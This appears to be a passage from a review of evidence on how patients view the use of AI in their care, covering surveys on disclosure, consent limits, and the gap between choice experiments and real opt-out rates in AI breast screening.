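Patients can react to AI only if they know about it. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients at a public hospital system in San Francisco that serves many disadvantaged people. They found that 84% of respondents knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of its use in diagnosis. Most respondents (92%) said they should be notified when AI is used in their care, 82% stressed oversight by clinicians, and about 64% would trust recommendations that an AI gave to their doctors.

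Only 313 people answered, a response rate of 5%. If half of the people who did not respond wanted notification, the true figure would be about 52% rather than the 92% found among respondents. Phelps and colleagues weighted the answers to match the hospital's patients more closely, but weighting cannot correct for people answering because they already cared about AI. The survey shows that some patients strongly want to know, but it does not reliably measure how many.

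Interviews show more disagreement. One patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools are the plumber's own business. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some physicians in the same study thought that telling patients about the use of AI was part of respecting their autonomy, while others doubted the value of telling them.

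Telling patients that AI is used in their care does not always give them a choice about it. In the commentary *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, Jackson (2026) points out that a patient could refuse software that writes up the doctor's notes, but a hospital cannot switch off some of its other AI for one person. With an AI sepsis alert, the patient may also be too ill to discuss it.

Doctors also have a reason not to disclose that they use AI, because the advertisement experiment suggests that doing so could drive patients away. What they disclose probably matters, though. The advertisements said only what the doctor used AI for, whereas participants in the rash experiment also learned how well the AI performed and who had approved it, and favorable information on either made them more willing to choose it. A patient who hears only that a hospital uses AI can't judge how much to trust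 it. It would be more useful to hear what the AI does, who checks it and how it performed on that hospital's patients, but a hospital that has never tested its AI could not report its performance.

### Imagined and real choices

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining that they are patients, and none of the 27 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared these choices with what people did later. Someone with a real rash might accept whichever appointment came first. The rash experiment could not test this because waiting time did not vary, and all visits cost the same. In a place with few doctors, AI's main attraction may be that it is available the same day.

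People's actual behavior in breast screening can differ from their answers in choice experiments. In the Australian choice experiment *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, people said they would skip screening in an average of 1.9 of 8 choices if their preferred AI option came into use. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out of a real evaluation of AI in Aberdeen, Scotland.

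The women in Aberdeen had much less reason to refuse, because they all still had the usual reading by two people and the AI could only prompt an extra check, whereas some of the Australian options replaced a human reader. Opting out also takes effort, so some women who stayed in may have given the AI no thought. The low number of refusals shows that women tolerated AI as an addition to normal care, but not that they would have trusted it to replace a radiologist.

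*Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that about 36% of women at ten US practices chose to pay for AI-enhanced mammography. Women at higher risk were more likely to enroll. The researchers who presented the results worked for DeepHealth, a company that develops AI for mammography. An expert radiologist also reviewed the images whenever the first radiologist and the AI disagreed, so the women may have been paying for the expert as much as for the AI. A clinic could test this by offering some women the AI alone and others the expert alone at the same price, and counting how many accept each.
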